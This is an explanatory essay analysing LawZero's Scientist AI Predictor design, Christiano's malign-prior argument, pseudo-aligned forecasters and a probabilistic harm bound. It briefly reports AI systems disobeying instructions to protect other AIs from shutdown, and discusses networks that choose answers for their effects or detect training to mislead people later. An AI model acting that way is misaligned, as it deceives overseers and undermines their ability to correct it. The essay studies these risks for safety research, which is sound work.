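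The condition seems weaker as a defense against resource seeking. More computing power also reduces approximation error, so it could still be useful to a learned tool selector, and more so if the selector's success is measured across many queries. Restricting each call to the current query and allowing only a short list of tools both help. Bengio and colleagues want ordinary code with explicit rules to manage the calls, and they leave the design of a full agent with tools outside their paper. Consequence invariance also rules out training the Predictor on the effects of its calls.

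Tossing the coin again changes the record and therefore the correct answer, so it isn't a correction of this kind. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposed a cycle for running new experiments. The AI holds several theories, and a separate generator proposes experiments that would probably reduce the uncertainty among them. The AI also acts as a guardrail by screening out dangerous or unethical proposals, and people carry out the rest. The paper warns that even here a system might tamper with the sources of its information. It proposes excluding such tampering from the possible experiments and modeling the AI's own computations as outside the world under study. The goal of learning more then belongs to the people who run the cycle, although a generator trained to maximize information would resemble the query network.

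### An explanation with an agent inside it

Hypothesis search can also lead to action without any reward for gathering evidence, if the best explanation of the data contains an agent. Such a hypothesis is usually harmless, as when a detective predicts what a burglar will do. In 2016, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a stranger case, in which the agent inside the hypothesis knows that someone is using the hypothesis to make predictions.

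His argument concerns the universal prior, or Solomonoff prior, an idealized way of predicting any sequence of data. Its hypotheses are all the computer programs that could produce the sequence, and each extra bit of length halves a program's weight. Suppose someone uses it to predict what a camera will record and bases important decisions on the predictions.

1. Some short programs simulate whole universes with simple laws of physics, and in some of those universes intelligent life evolves and lasts a very long time.
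2. The inhabitants may work out that in other universes people use the universal prior to make decisions, and may want to influence those people.
3. They take control of some part of their own universe that a short program could read off as its output, and write there exactly what the camera will record.
4. Their program fits all the data so far, and it may be shorter than the intended one, which has to describe our universe and then say where in it the camera is.
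5. At a moment that matters, they write something else, and the prediction goes wrong in the way they want.

The scoring criterion is neutral, since it depends only on a program's length and fit. Suppose the intended program is 1,000 bits long and the program with the inhabitants is 990. The second then has 1,024 times the weight of the first, and no amount of past data changes this while both fit perfectly. The system's predictions serve the inhabitants' goal even though the criterion has no goal.

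The Scientist AI paper of 2025 replies that a hidden agenda would count against a theory in two ways. Writing an agent with goals into a causal theory takes extra bits, probably many more than ten, and ten alone would divide the theory's prior by 1,024. An agenda would also tend to make the theory's predictions worse, and a network with limited computing power that used some of it to plan a takeover would have less for everything else. The paper adds that this threat needs more research.

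The first penalty applies to an agent that someone adds to an otherwise honest theory. Christiano's inhabitants evolve when a short program runs, so nobody has to describe them, and whether their program is the shorter one depends on the details. The second penalty is also weaker than it seems, because the inhabitants predict correctly until the moment that matters. The limit on computing power is the stronger part of the reply. Simulating a universe until it produces a civilization takes far more computation than predicting a camera's output should, and a network that could do it would probably have no need to.

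*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, a post by a former skeptic, explains where the shorter program might save its bits. The universal prior doesn't assume that it is running on a computer in the world, so the intended program has to specify that the data come from a camera and not, say, from the inside of a star. Inhabitants who want to influence decisions would only bother with places where someone makes decisions, so their program doesn't have to specify most of this information. The post still lists many conditions for this to work, including that their universe is simple, produces intelligent life fairly soon, and has enormous computing power to spare, and that its inhabitants care a great deal about other universes. Each important moment that passes without interference is also evidence against their program. The post's guess is that the universal prior probably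 isn't malign in practice.

### What an error bound allows

A commenter on that post argued that the worry is unnecessary because a predictor that averages over programs provably can't do much worse in total than any one of them. In the example above, its log loss over all time can exceed the intended program's by at most about ten bits.

But a bound of ten bits still allows one very bad forecast. Suppose the intended program is sure that a bank run is coming, and the inhabitants' program gives the run a probability of 0.001. The combined forecast is 0.002, and this one mistake uses up about nine bits. Afterwards the two programs have nearly equal weight, so a second lie would have much less influence. The bound limits the total error but doesn't control when the errors occur. Another commenter made this point and added that an agent could also lie about hypothetical questions whose premises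 never come true. The commenter offered perhaps $400 for a post showing that error bounds do rule out such agents. LawZero's design relies on hypothetical questions about what each forecast would cause, so that second kind of lie would matter to it.

The ideal itself also has a problem, because no computer can calculate the universal prior. *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* objects that the inhabitants, who live inside programs, therefore can't use or simulate it either, although presentations of the argument such as Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* have them searching for universes where someone uses it. Allowing only programs up to a certain length and running time fixes the problem and keeps a similar error bound. But a limit on running time would probably exclude full simulations of both our own universe and Christiano's. The remaining programs would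 be efficient shortcuts for prediction, and one of them might be a predictor that runs its own search, which would raise the original question again at a smaller scale.

Bengio and colleagues address the problem through their assumptions about the posterior. They expect that under a broad, neutral prior, few theories would contain the coordinated machinery that a harmful plan needs. They also expect that an agent in an explanation would appear in the Explainer's statements, where people could see it, as long as the network can express its knowledge in words. Their simplest safety result, for a Predictor that matches the posterior exactly, assumes that the posterior is safe with its guardrail in place. If Christiano's argument applied to their prior, that assumption could fail even with perfect training.

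### Whether a better search brings the agents back

An exact Bayesian keeps track of every hypothesis, which makes a safeguard possible. Suppose a hypothesis with no agent in it has a posterior of 0.3, one containing an agent has 0.7, and a rule releases a forecast only when all hypotheses with a posterior above 0.05 roughly agree. On most days both hypotheses put the probability of a bank run at 0.30, and the forecast is released. On the day the agent chooses to distort the forecast, its hypothesis gives 0.98, the two disagree, and the rule withholds the forecast.

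The honest hypothesis can block the forecast only if the search has found it. Some alignment researchers doubt that real training would find it, because gradient descent ends with a single network, roughly the easiest one to reach that performs well. If that network implements the hypothesis that contains the agent, there is no other hypothesis to block its forecast. Training several networks may not help much, since networks from the same process tend to make similar mistakes.

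Others reply that an efficient search can keep the protection. If it skips only hypotheses that are plainly wrong, its posterior is nearly the same as the exact one, and the honest hypothesis can still block a bad forecast. The protection fails if the search misses plausible hypotheses, but such a search would also be bad at science, which requires thinking of rival explanations and testing them against each other. On this view, the problem should shrink as the search improves.

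That seems right about how many hypotheses a good search would cover, but it leaves out how the search would work. To find good hypotheses quickly, something has to decide where to look next, and a very capable version of it may itself be choosing actions for their results. LawZero's design can tolerate an untrusted proposer because the choice of statements can't change the forecast of a consistent Predictor. A search that decides which hypotheses reach the scorer has more influence. If it drops "0.8 heads" from the coin problem, "fair" gets a probability of 1 and the forecast falls from 0.630 to 0.5, even though the scorer has applied Bayes' rule correctly to the hypotheses it was given. In this case, any goal would be in the part that proposes hypotheses.

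### A caller with a different target

A planner can also use a hypothesis scorer unchanged, by entering the desired outcome as if it had been observed. Suppose the player can keep the coin or exchange it for one that lands heads 60% of the time, and "kept the coin" and "exchanged it" are two hypotheses with equal priors. If the next toss is entered as heads, the likelihoods are 0.630 and 0.6, so the posterior for "kept the coin" is 0.630/1.230, or 0.512. If it is entered as tails, the posterior is 0.370/0.770, or 0.481. A player who acts on the top-ranked hypothesis will keep the coin when heads wins and exchange it when tails wins, which is the right choice both times.

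The scorer only applied Bayes' rule. The preference for heads or tails came from the caller, the part of the system that chose what to present as evidence. The 2025 Scientist AI paper warns of this danger, saying that asking the AI for plans could bring back the risks of instrumental goals even without a reward function, because sampling highly probable plans might resemble maximizing a reward.

Russo and colleagues did something similar when they put several callers on top of one kind of inference network. In the slot-machine tasks, one caller was their trained query network. Another tried the machine that the inference network rated most likely to be best, and stopped when its confidence passed a threshold. This second caller needed few pulls on average, but it sometimes went on for very long, and it missed the 90% target when there were many machines. They also used the trained system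 to earn payouts, by having it settle on the machine it identified as best once it stopped exploring. In the task with the coded machine, it lost less than standard methods designed to earn payouts, although it had been rewarded in training only for identifying the best machine.

John Wentworth, in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, proposed using this separation to make AI systems safe. He assumes that a network contains a general-purpose search that accepts a target as input, and that the network's internal concepts match ones people can recognize. Developers with good enough tools for inspecting networks could then find the search, find or compose the concept they want it to pursue, and make that concept its target. This would remove the problem of the network learning the wrong target in training. Developers would still have to pick the right target, and Wentworth doesn't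 think the method is robust enough to try on a superintelligence.

The discussion under the post was mainly about where the goal is in such a system. A critic distinguished two designs. The first consists entirely of a search for plans, and its mesa-objective is the fixed function that determines which results are good. The second formulates problems, hands each one to a search routine, and acts on the answers. The critic didn't think the second system was a mesa-optimizer, and asked what its mesa-objective would be. The search routine works toward one target after another, so none of them is the routine's own goal.

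Wentworth had the second design in mind. He answered that a search often calls itself on smaller problems, and that developers should change only the outermost call, which sets the problem that all the others serve. He thought people work this way too, and gave the example of a colleague whose job had included finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice and shipping books abroad by Christmas. The critic had expected that nobody could retarget a human like this, but accepted that a network might have the structure Wentworth described.

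If the target of the outermost call sets the system's goal, a learned criterion for ranking hypotheses would be one of the things that call uses to pursue it. Changing the criterion would make the system worse at judging evidence, whatever its goal, while changing the target would change what the system pursues without affecting that judgment. The network as a whole could then have a goal even though its scorer has none.

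Another commenter doubted that a search can serve new targets so easily. The chess program Stockfish searches through moves, but much of its strength comes from shortcuts for estimating who will win. If its target were to end up with as many pawns as possible, the search would still run, but the shortcuts and the table of solved endgames would be useless. Wentworth argues that some shortcuts depend on the surroundings and not on the target. In a maze, for instance, the straight-line distance between two points is a useful guide for reaching any destination.

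Scores for hypotheses seem closer to the maze than to Stockfish. An estimate that the coin is bent helps a player whether they want heads or tails, and an accurate account of how depositors react to forecasts is as useful for causing a bank run as for preventing one. Almost any planner can therefore easily use a good hypothesis scorer. The part that decides which hypotheses to examine may be harder to reuse, because training could have tuned it to the questions that came up most often.

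In LawZero's design, people write the code that calls the Predictor. Bengio and colleagues say that a system can be an agent even if its Predictor isn't, since the surrounding code may also consult an untrusted agent and use the Predictor to check that agent's proposals. According to the 2025 paper, even a simple loop that feeds the AI's answers and new observations into its next query would turn it into an agent, so the paper recommends starting each query afresh. An auditor can read such code and see what goal it serves. If training has built the part that calls the Predictor into the network's weights, there is no code like this to read, and researchers who have found a neutral scorer in the network would still have to find out what calls it.

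## Whether training on fixed data can produce a criterion about outcomes

LawZero would train the Predictor on a fixed record of observations. The Predictor's answers during training can't change that record, so training can't reward it for influencing events. But a network that had learned to influence events might have the same loss on such a record as one that hadn't.

### Two networks with the same loss

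The bank example, in which a run has probability 0.98 after a forecast of 0.5 or more and 0.30 after a lower one, shows how this could happen. Suppose two networks learn from thousands of past cases, half with high forecasts and half with low ones. Each network reads the institute's published forecast and estimates the probability of a run. The first network prefers explanations that fit the data. The second has learned the same facts about depositors, but it chooses whichever answer will prove right. It can't affect the outcome of a past case, so its best answers are the same as the first network's, 0.98 after a high forecast and 0.30 after a low one. Both networks have an average loss of 0.354 nats.

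The two networks differ once the institute uses their answers. As in LawZero's design, the institute's code looks for a forecast that would still be accurate once published. With the first network's answers, it finds 0.98 and 0.30, as before, and publishes 0.30. The second network answers 0.98 for every forecast the code asks about, so the code finds only 0.98 and publishes it, and there is almost always a run. The second network's expected loss is 0.098, against 0.611 for the first. Nobody discovers that the second network's answer about low forecasts was false, because an institute using it never publishes a low forecast.

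In the 2019 paper's terms, the second network is pseudo-aligned, like the maze agent that seeks red things instead of doors. More past cases of the same kind wouldn't reveal this.

The objective that Bengio and colleagues propose breaks the tie in principle, because it also scores answers to hypothetical questions, such as what would follow a low forecast, by how far they are from the posterior. They assume that every future event shares its causal mechanism with some past event, so that tomorrow's depositors respond as earlier ones did. The second network's false answer about low forecasts would therefore raise its loss, and perfect training would correct that answer. Real training stops earlier and may leave errors that add little to the loss. It then matters how likely those errors are to form a pattern that serves some outcome.

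### Why training might not find the second network

In addition to everything the first network needs, the second has to represent its own answers as causes, identify which questions concern events it can still affect, and compare the results of different answers. None of this lowers the loss on past cases, and it uses capacity that could have improved the forecasts.

In the online discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a commenter defending the paper's approach described a spectrum of training methods. At one end, a system learns from a company's stock price while taking many actions per second for years. Today's language models, which developers reward for results on much shorter tasks, are far from that end. At the other end, the training signal depends on a system's outputs and not on their effects. The commenter thought that a competent system trained in the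 first way would almost certainly be a powerful agent, and that one trained in the second way was much less likely to be. But the second kind of training could still produce an agent by accident, since nobody understands training well enough to rule it out.

Bengio (2025) argues in the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* that training is unlikely to produce by chance a predictor whose errors serve a difficult goal, because such predictors fill an exponentially small part of the space of predictors. (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows.) For the game of Go, he supposes that about one move in 100 is good and that a player has to find about 100 good moves to beat a reasonable opponent. A policy that moves at random would then win with probability 0.01¹⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰. He measures how agentic a winning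 policy is by the negative base-2 logarithm of this probability, about 664 bits.

Go also shows the limit of this argument. A network that learns only to predict experts' moves from old game records can learn to play well, although nobody rewards it for winning. Winning policies are just as rare here, but the records lead training toward them because the experts were trying to win. The rarity of a policy makes training unlikely to reach it by luck, but fixed data can still guide training toward it.

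### How a fixed record could still lead there

Most text comes from people with goals, and a model that learns to continue their text may learn to act on similar goals. Bengio raised this possibility in an April 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin for 80,000 Hours. His example was peer preservation, in which AI systems disobey instructions to protect other AIs from shutdown. He argued that protecting another AI doesn't obviously help a system earn reward, whereas people often protect others like themselves. *AI Safety* (2026) suggests the same explanation. The evidence is indirect, since the systems that do this have usually also gone through reinforcement learning. If this explanation is right, training on fixed data doesn't by itself prevent a model from learning such goals, because language models learn to continue text from a fixed dataset.

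LawZero's answer is contextualization, which rewrites a con artist's letter as a report that someone wrote it. Bengio and colleagues also say that the Predictor wouldn't start out as an existing language model, which might bring human drives with it. But the Predictor would still have to model con artists well, and a network that models people's plans already contains much of what a planner needs. Using that machinery to choose its own answers might take only a small change. "Answer so that you will prove right" is about as short a rule as "report the posterior", so a preference for simple networks may not favor the second rule by much. If neither the loss nor simplicity determines which rule the network learns, chance does, since two training runs on the same data can produce different networks.

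Training can also create the incentive without any new data, if it simulates the effects of the network's answers. Suppose a bank run has probability 0.3 + 0.5r after a published forecast of r. A forecast of 0.6 matches the probability that results from publishing it, and its expected loss is 0.673. Suppose the developers then have the network simulate publishing r, and adjust its weights to lower the simulated loss, taking into account how r affects the depositors. The forecast rises to about 0.82, and the probability of a run rises from 0.60 to 0.71. The forecast is now too high by 0.11, but its expected loss has fallen to 0.638 because runs have become easier to predict.

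Bengio wants to rule out such anticipated interactions between the network and the world as well as actual ones. Bengio and colleagues do this by treating the published forecast as a fixed input whenever training adjusts the weights. They also describe a way to split the objective in two:

J(Q) = J_past(Q_past; D_n) + J_future(Q_future; sg(Q_past))

Here D_n is the record of n observations, Q_past is the network's answers about the record and its causes, and Q_future is its answers about later events. sg, for "stop-gradient", marks something that training treats as constant. Forecasts must follow from the network's explanations of the past, and training can't change those explanations to make the imagined future more predictable. Bengio and colleagues haven't yet worked out whether this split satisfies their formal definition of consequence invariance.

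### The bound

Bengio and colleagues also try to limit the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor, whatever the cause. The designers name a harmful event H, such as a system escaping human oversight. The residual risk of a Predictor is the amount by which deploying it behind its guardrail raises the log odds of H, compared with a system that never answers. A Predictor is dangerous if its residual risk exceeds A_safe, a threshold the designers also choose. For example, suppose H has probability 1% when the system never answers, and A_safe is 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2. A Predictor is then dangerous if deploying it more than doubles the odds of H, raising the probability of H above about 2%. The posterior supplies these probabilities, so the definition excludes dangers that the evidence doesn't reveal.

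The theorem is

P(the Predictor at training step t is dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

To define the two factors, one sorts all possible networks into loss bands, each containing networks with about the same loss.

- **R_shell** describes networks before training. Developers start training from random weights, and a few such networks will happen to fall in any given band. Some fraction of those are dangerous, and R_shell is the largest such fraction in any band.
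- **C_bad** describes what training adds. It limits the factor by which training can raise the dangerous fraction within a band, at any step.

Suppose that one random network in a million is dangerous in a high-loss band, and one in 100,000 in a low-loss band. R_shell is then 0.00001. If training multiplies each fraction by at most 50, the dangerous fraction is at most 0.0005 in each band, and therefore at most 0.0005 overall, however training moves networks between the bands. The proof uses the same reasoning.

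The assumptions therefore carry the result, and there are four main ones.

1. Dangerous networks are rare in every band. This is a claim about networks in general, and no theorem establishes it for a realistic design.
2. Training doesn't make dangerous networks much more common than other networks with the same loss. Consequence invariance supports this by removing any signal that rewards effects on the world, but it doesn't exclude accidental correlations.
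3. The prior and the dataset are neutral, so that nobody has arranged for the posterior itself to lead to harm. An agent inside a highly ranked hypothesis could also violate this.
4. The posterior would be safe if people deployed it behind the guardrail. The guardrail checks answers one at a time, and this doesn't guarantee that they are safe together. If 50 answers each raised the log odds of harm by 0.09 and the effects added up, they would raise a 1% chance of harm to 48%.

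The formal condition requires only that C_bad be finite, but a useful bound needs C_bad to be much smaller than 1/R_shell. If R_shell were 10⁻²⁰ and C_bad were 10²⁰, the bound would be 1 and would exclude nothing.

### Whether dangerous errors are independent

Bengio and colleagues expect R_shell to be small because serious harm usually takes many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a Predictor is the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, and a particular harm happens only if it approves 100 dangerous replies to each of 100 users. If one network in 100 makes any given mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the fraction of networks that make all 10,000 is 0.01¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰'⁰⁰⁰. They present this as an illustration and note that the theorem doesn't assume independence.

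The illustration changes if the mistakes share a cause. Suppose one network in 100 has a single flaw that produces all 10,000 mistakes, such as giving the hypothesis of harm half its proper weight. Each mistake still has probability 0.01, but so do all 10,000 together. A goal would be a flaw of this kind, since a network that chose its answers to bring about one outcome wouldn't need a separate accident for each mistake. R_shell therefore depends on how often networks contain a single feature that could coordinate their errors.

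### A special case with numbers

A special case in the paper replaces independence with geometry. The ways in which a network's answers can differ from the posterior are directions in a space of d dimensions. Networks in one band all lie at the same distance from the posterior, and every direction is equally likely. Mathematicians call this the isotropic case. Only m of the dimensions bear on harm, and a network is dangerous if those m account for at least a share v of its total squared deviation. On average they account for m/d. For any v above that average, Bengio and colleagues give this bound on the dangerous fraction:

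exp[−(d/2) × D(v ‖ m/d)], where D(a ‖ b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b))

With 1,000 dimensions, 10 of them harm-relevant, the average share is 0.01, so at a threshold of 0.1 a dangerous network needs ten times the average. D is 0.1 × ln 10 + 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.99), or 0.1445. Multiplying D by 500 gives 72.2, and exp(−72.2) is about 4 × 10⁻³².

That number is too small to be a valid bound. The share follows a beta distribution, as the paper states, and the exact probability that it reaches 0.1 is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁸. The formula seems to have the two arguments of D in the wrong order. The standard Chernoff bound uses D(m/d ‖ v), which is 0.0713 here and gives 3 × 10⁻¹⁶. The correction halves the exponent, but dangerous networks remain extremely rare in this example.

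With 20 dimensions, 10 of them harm-relevant, and a threshold of 0.6, the average share is already 0.5. The bound is then about 0.82 for either order of the arguments.

| | 1,000 dimensions, 10 harm-relevant, threshold 0.1 | 20 dimensions, 10 harm-relevant, threshold 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Average harm-relevant share | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Formula as printed | 4 × 10⁻³² | 0.82 |
| Formula with the arguments exchanged | 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.82 |
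| Exact dangerous fraction | 6 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.27 |

Both columns could describe the same network. Suppose its answers can vary in 1,000 directions, but the loss hardly changes along 20 of them. Networks in one band would spread far along those 20 flat directions and stay close to the posterior along the rest. If 10 of those 20 are related to harm, the second column is the better description, and more than a quarter of the networks in the band are dangerous. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate can fail in this way, so their conclusion depends on the assumption that dangerous errors do not lie along common, flat directions.

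An error can add little to the training loss and still be harmful. Suppose that safety questions make up a tenth of training, spread evenly over a million questions, and that a harmful plan depends on 100 of them. A network that answers 0.01 to each of those 100, when the posterior is 0.30, raises its average log loss by less than 0.00001 nats. Errors on many harmless but obscure questions add just as little, so the important quantity is the share of these low-loss errors that bears on harm. Bengio and colleagues require training to give safety questions substantial weight in total, which helps, but that weight may be spread too thinly for errors about any one plan to add much loss.

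Their full version of the bound for a single band has four terms:

dangerous fraction ≤ exp[K + K₀ + ln N − S]

S measures how rare dangerous errors are, and is 35.7 in the corrected first example. N is the number of different error patterns that would cause the harm. K₀ allows for random starting weights that favor such patterns, and K allows for training that happens to favor them, for instance because dangerous networks have unusual gradients. Bengio and colleagues expect K and ln N to grow with the number of harm-relevant dimensions, not with the much larger total. If K₀ is zero, and K and ln N each equal the number of harm-relevant dimensions, which is 10 in the first example, the bound is exp(10 + 10 − 35.7), or about one in 6 million. If K and ln N are twice as large, the bound is exp(20 + 20 − 35.7), which is above 1 and so rules nothing out. Nobody has measured K or N for a real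 network, so it isn't yet known which case applies.

### The reply about inner optimizers

Hubinger and colleagues feared that a network could come to contain an optimizer with its own aim. Bengio and colleagues don't rule this out. If training reached the exact minimum, the Predictor's answers would equal the posterior, and an inner optimizer couldn't change them. If training stops short of the minimum, they argue, the source of the errors doesn't matter. To cause the harm, an inner optimizer would have to produce the same coordinated pattern of errors as any other cause, and they count networks by that pattern in their bound. Training on fixed data also doesn't reward the current network for trying to influence later datasets.

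They add that the Explainer's statements would tend to expose such an optimizer, just as they would an agent inside a hypothesis, and that the objective would penalize statements that only seemed to support the answer. But they concede that a network might have beliefs it can't put into words, and that an optimizer could then still distort the network's safety-critical answers.

This reply extends the bound to inner optimizers, but it gives little independent reason to think they are rare. An optimizer that stayed accurate in training and misled people afterwards would also have to distinguish questions asked during training from those asked later. It might use dates in the query or signs of the training process. Researchers at LawZero have found that language models can recognize dropout, a technique developers have used during training that randomly switches off parts of a network, and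 they discuss whether this could let a model detect that it is being trained.

The bound also counts only harms the designers put into H. The second network in the bank example is dangerous if H includes bank runs, but it may count as safe if H covers only escapes from human oversight, though it still chooses its answers for their effects. So even a very small bound wouldn't show that a network has no criterion about outcomes. LawZero's announcement of July 2, 2026 says the Predictor "has no stake" in the outcomes its predictions bring about. In the version of the paper dated July 14, Bengio and colleagues write that it "is given no stake", which is easier to defend because it describes what training supplies, not what the network ends up with.

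### Criticisms

Much of the published criticism concerns the 2025 proposal and predates the bound. In the discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a critic argued that the paper draws too sharp a line between agents and non-agents, because a network trained only to classify chess moves by quality would become a player as soon as people called its outputs "moves". A defender of the approach replied that powerful agents are worrying because their outputs are selected to cause certain outcomes even when people try to prevent them. Such an agent changes its answer if people plan to respond differently, whereas a question-answerer that follows the truth does not (leaving aside self-fulfilling predictions). By that standard, the chess classifier has no goal, and the person who always plays its top-rated move supplies one.

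Another commenter in the discussion objected that people would use such a system in obvious ways. They might ask what code to put in a robot and then put it there. The commenter wondered whether an answerer trained only on truth could still push the world in some direction when used this way. This seems possible if its errors lean one way. A network that consistently underestimated the danger of giving AI systems more computing power would keep approving requests for it, and the result would look like a plan to acquire computing power. The critic similarly said that something equivalent to a persistent goal could arise wherever a system's model of the world doesn't match reality, even without a hidden goal.

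One commenter objected that a method that avoids outcome-based training may produce less agency for a given amount of computing power but need more computing power to reach the same ability, and that the extra power could bring the agency back. As an extreme case, the commenter imagined drawing a network's weights at random until one draw had a low loss, which few people would expect to be safer than gradient descent. This objection applies to the later bound, because R_shell describes networks drawn in this way. R_shell is low only if these networks are safe, and the comment gives a reason to doubt that they would be.

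*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a note on an apparently earlier harm bound by Bengio and collaborators, describes how such guarantees typically put the danger beyond some boundary and guarantee safety if the boundary holds. The note's question is whether anyone can enforce the boundary without already assuming what the guarantee was supposed to prove. The same question applies to the new bound, whose boundary is the condition that training doesn't concentrate on dangerous networks. Showing that C_bad is small would be most of what is needed to show that training is safe.

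Critics have also suggested that a Predictor could influence its successors, since its answers affect events that later datasets record. Bengio and colleagues allow developers to add such events to the data for later training. If the institute always publishes a forecast of 0.98 for weak-looking banks, the next dataset will contain no weak-looking bank with a low forecast, and so no evidence that a low forecast would have prevented a bank run. This loop can preserve an error without rewarding any Predictor for it. It would reward influence only if the developers also chose among successive Predictors by their track records, which consequence invariance rules out.

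### Experiments

Bengio and colleagues propose experiments on the bound but report none. Researchers could train many networks, sort them into narrow loss bands, and search each band for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but a search that found none wouldn't prove it, because it might have missed some. Measuring R_shell directly is impractical, since networks with random weights almost never reach the low losses of trained ones. A second test would check whether quantities that training responds to, such as gradients or the curvature of the loss, predict which networks in a band are dangerous. If they did, K would be large.

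Researchers could try a version of the first test on the bank example by training thousands of small networks on the same past cases and letting each network's answers decide what a simulated institute publishes. Within each loss band, they would count the networks that falsely answer 0.98 about low forecasts. Kenton and colleagues' causal test, which here means changing how the simulated depositors respond, could then separate networks that choose answers for their effects from those with a fixed error. Small networks might fail to adapt only because they can't represent the effects of their own answers, so a reassuring result would be weak evidence about larger ones.
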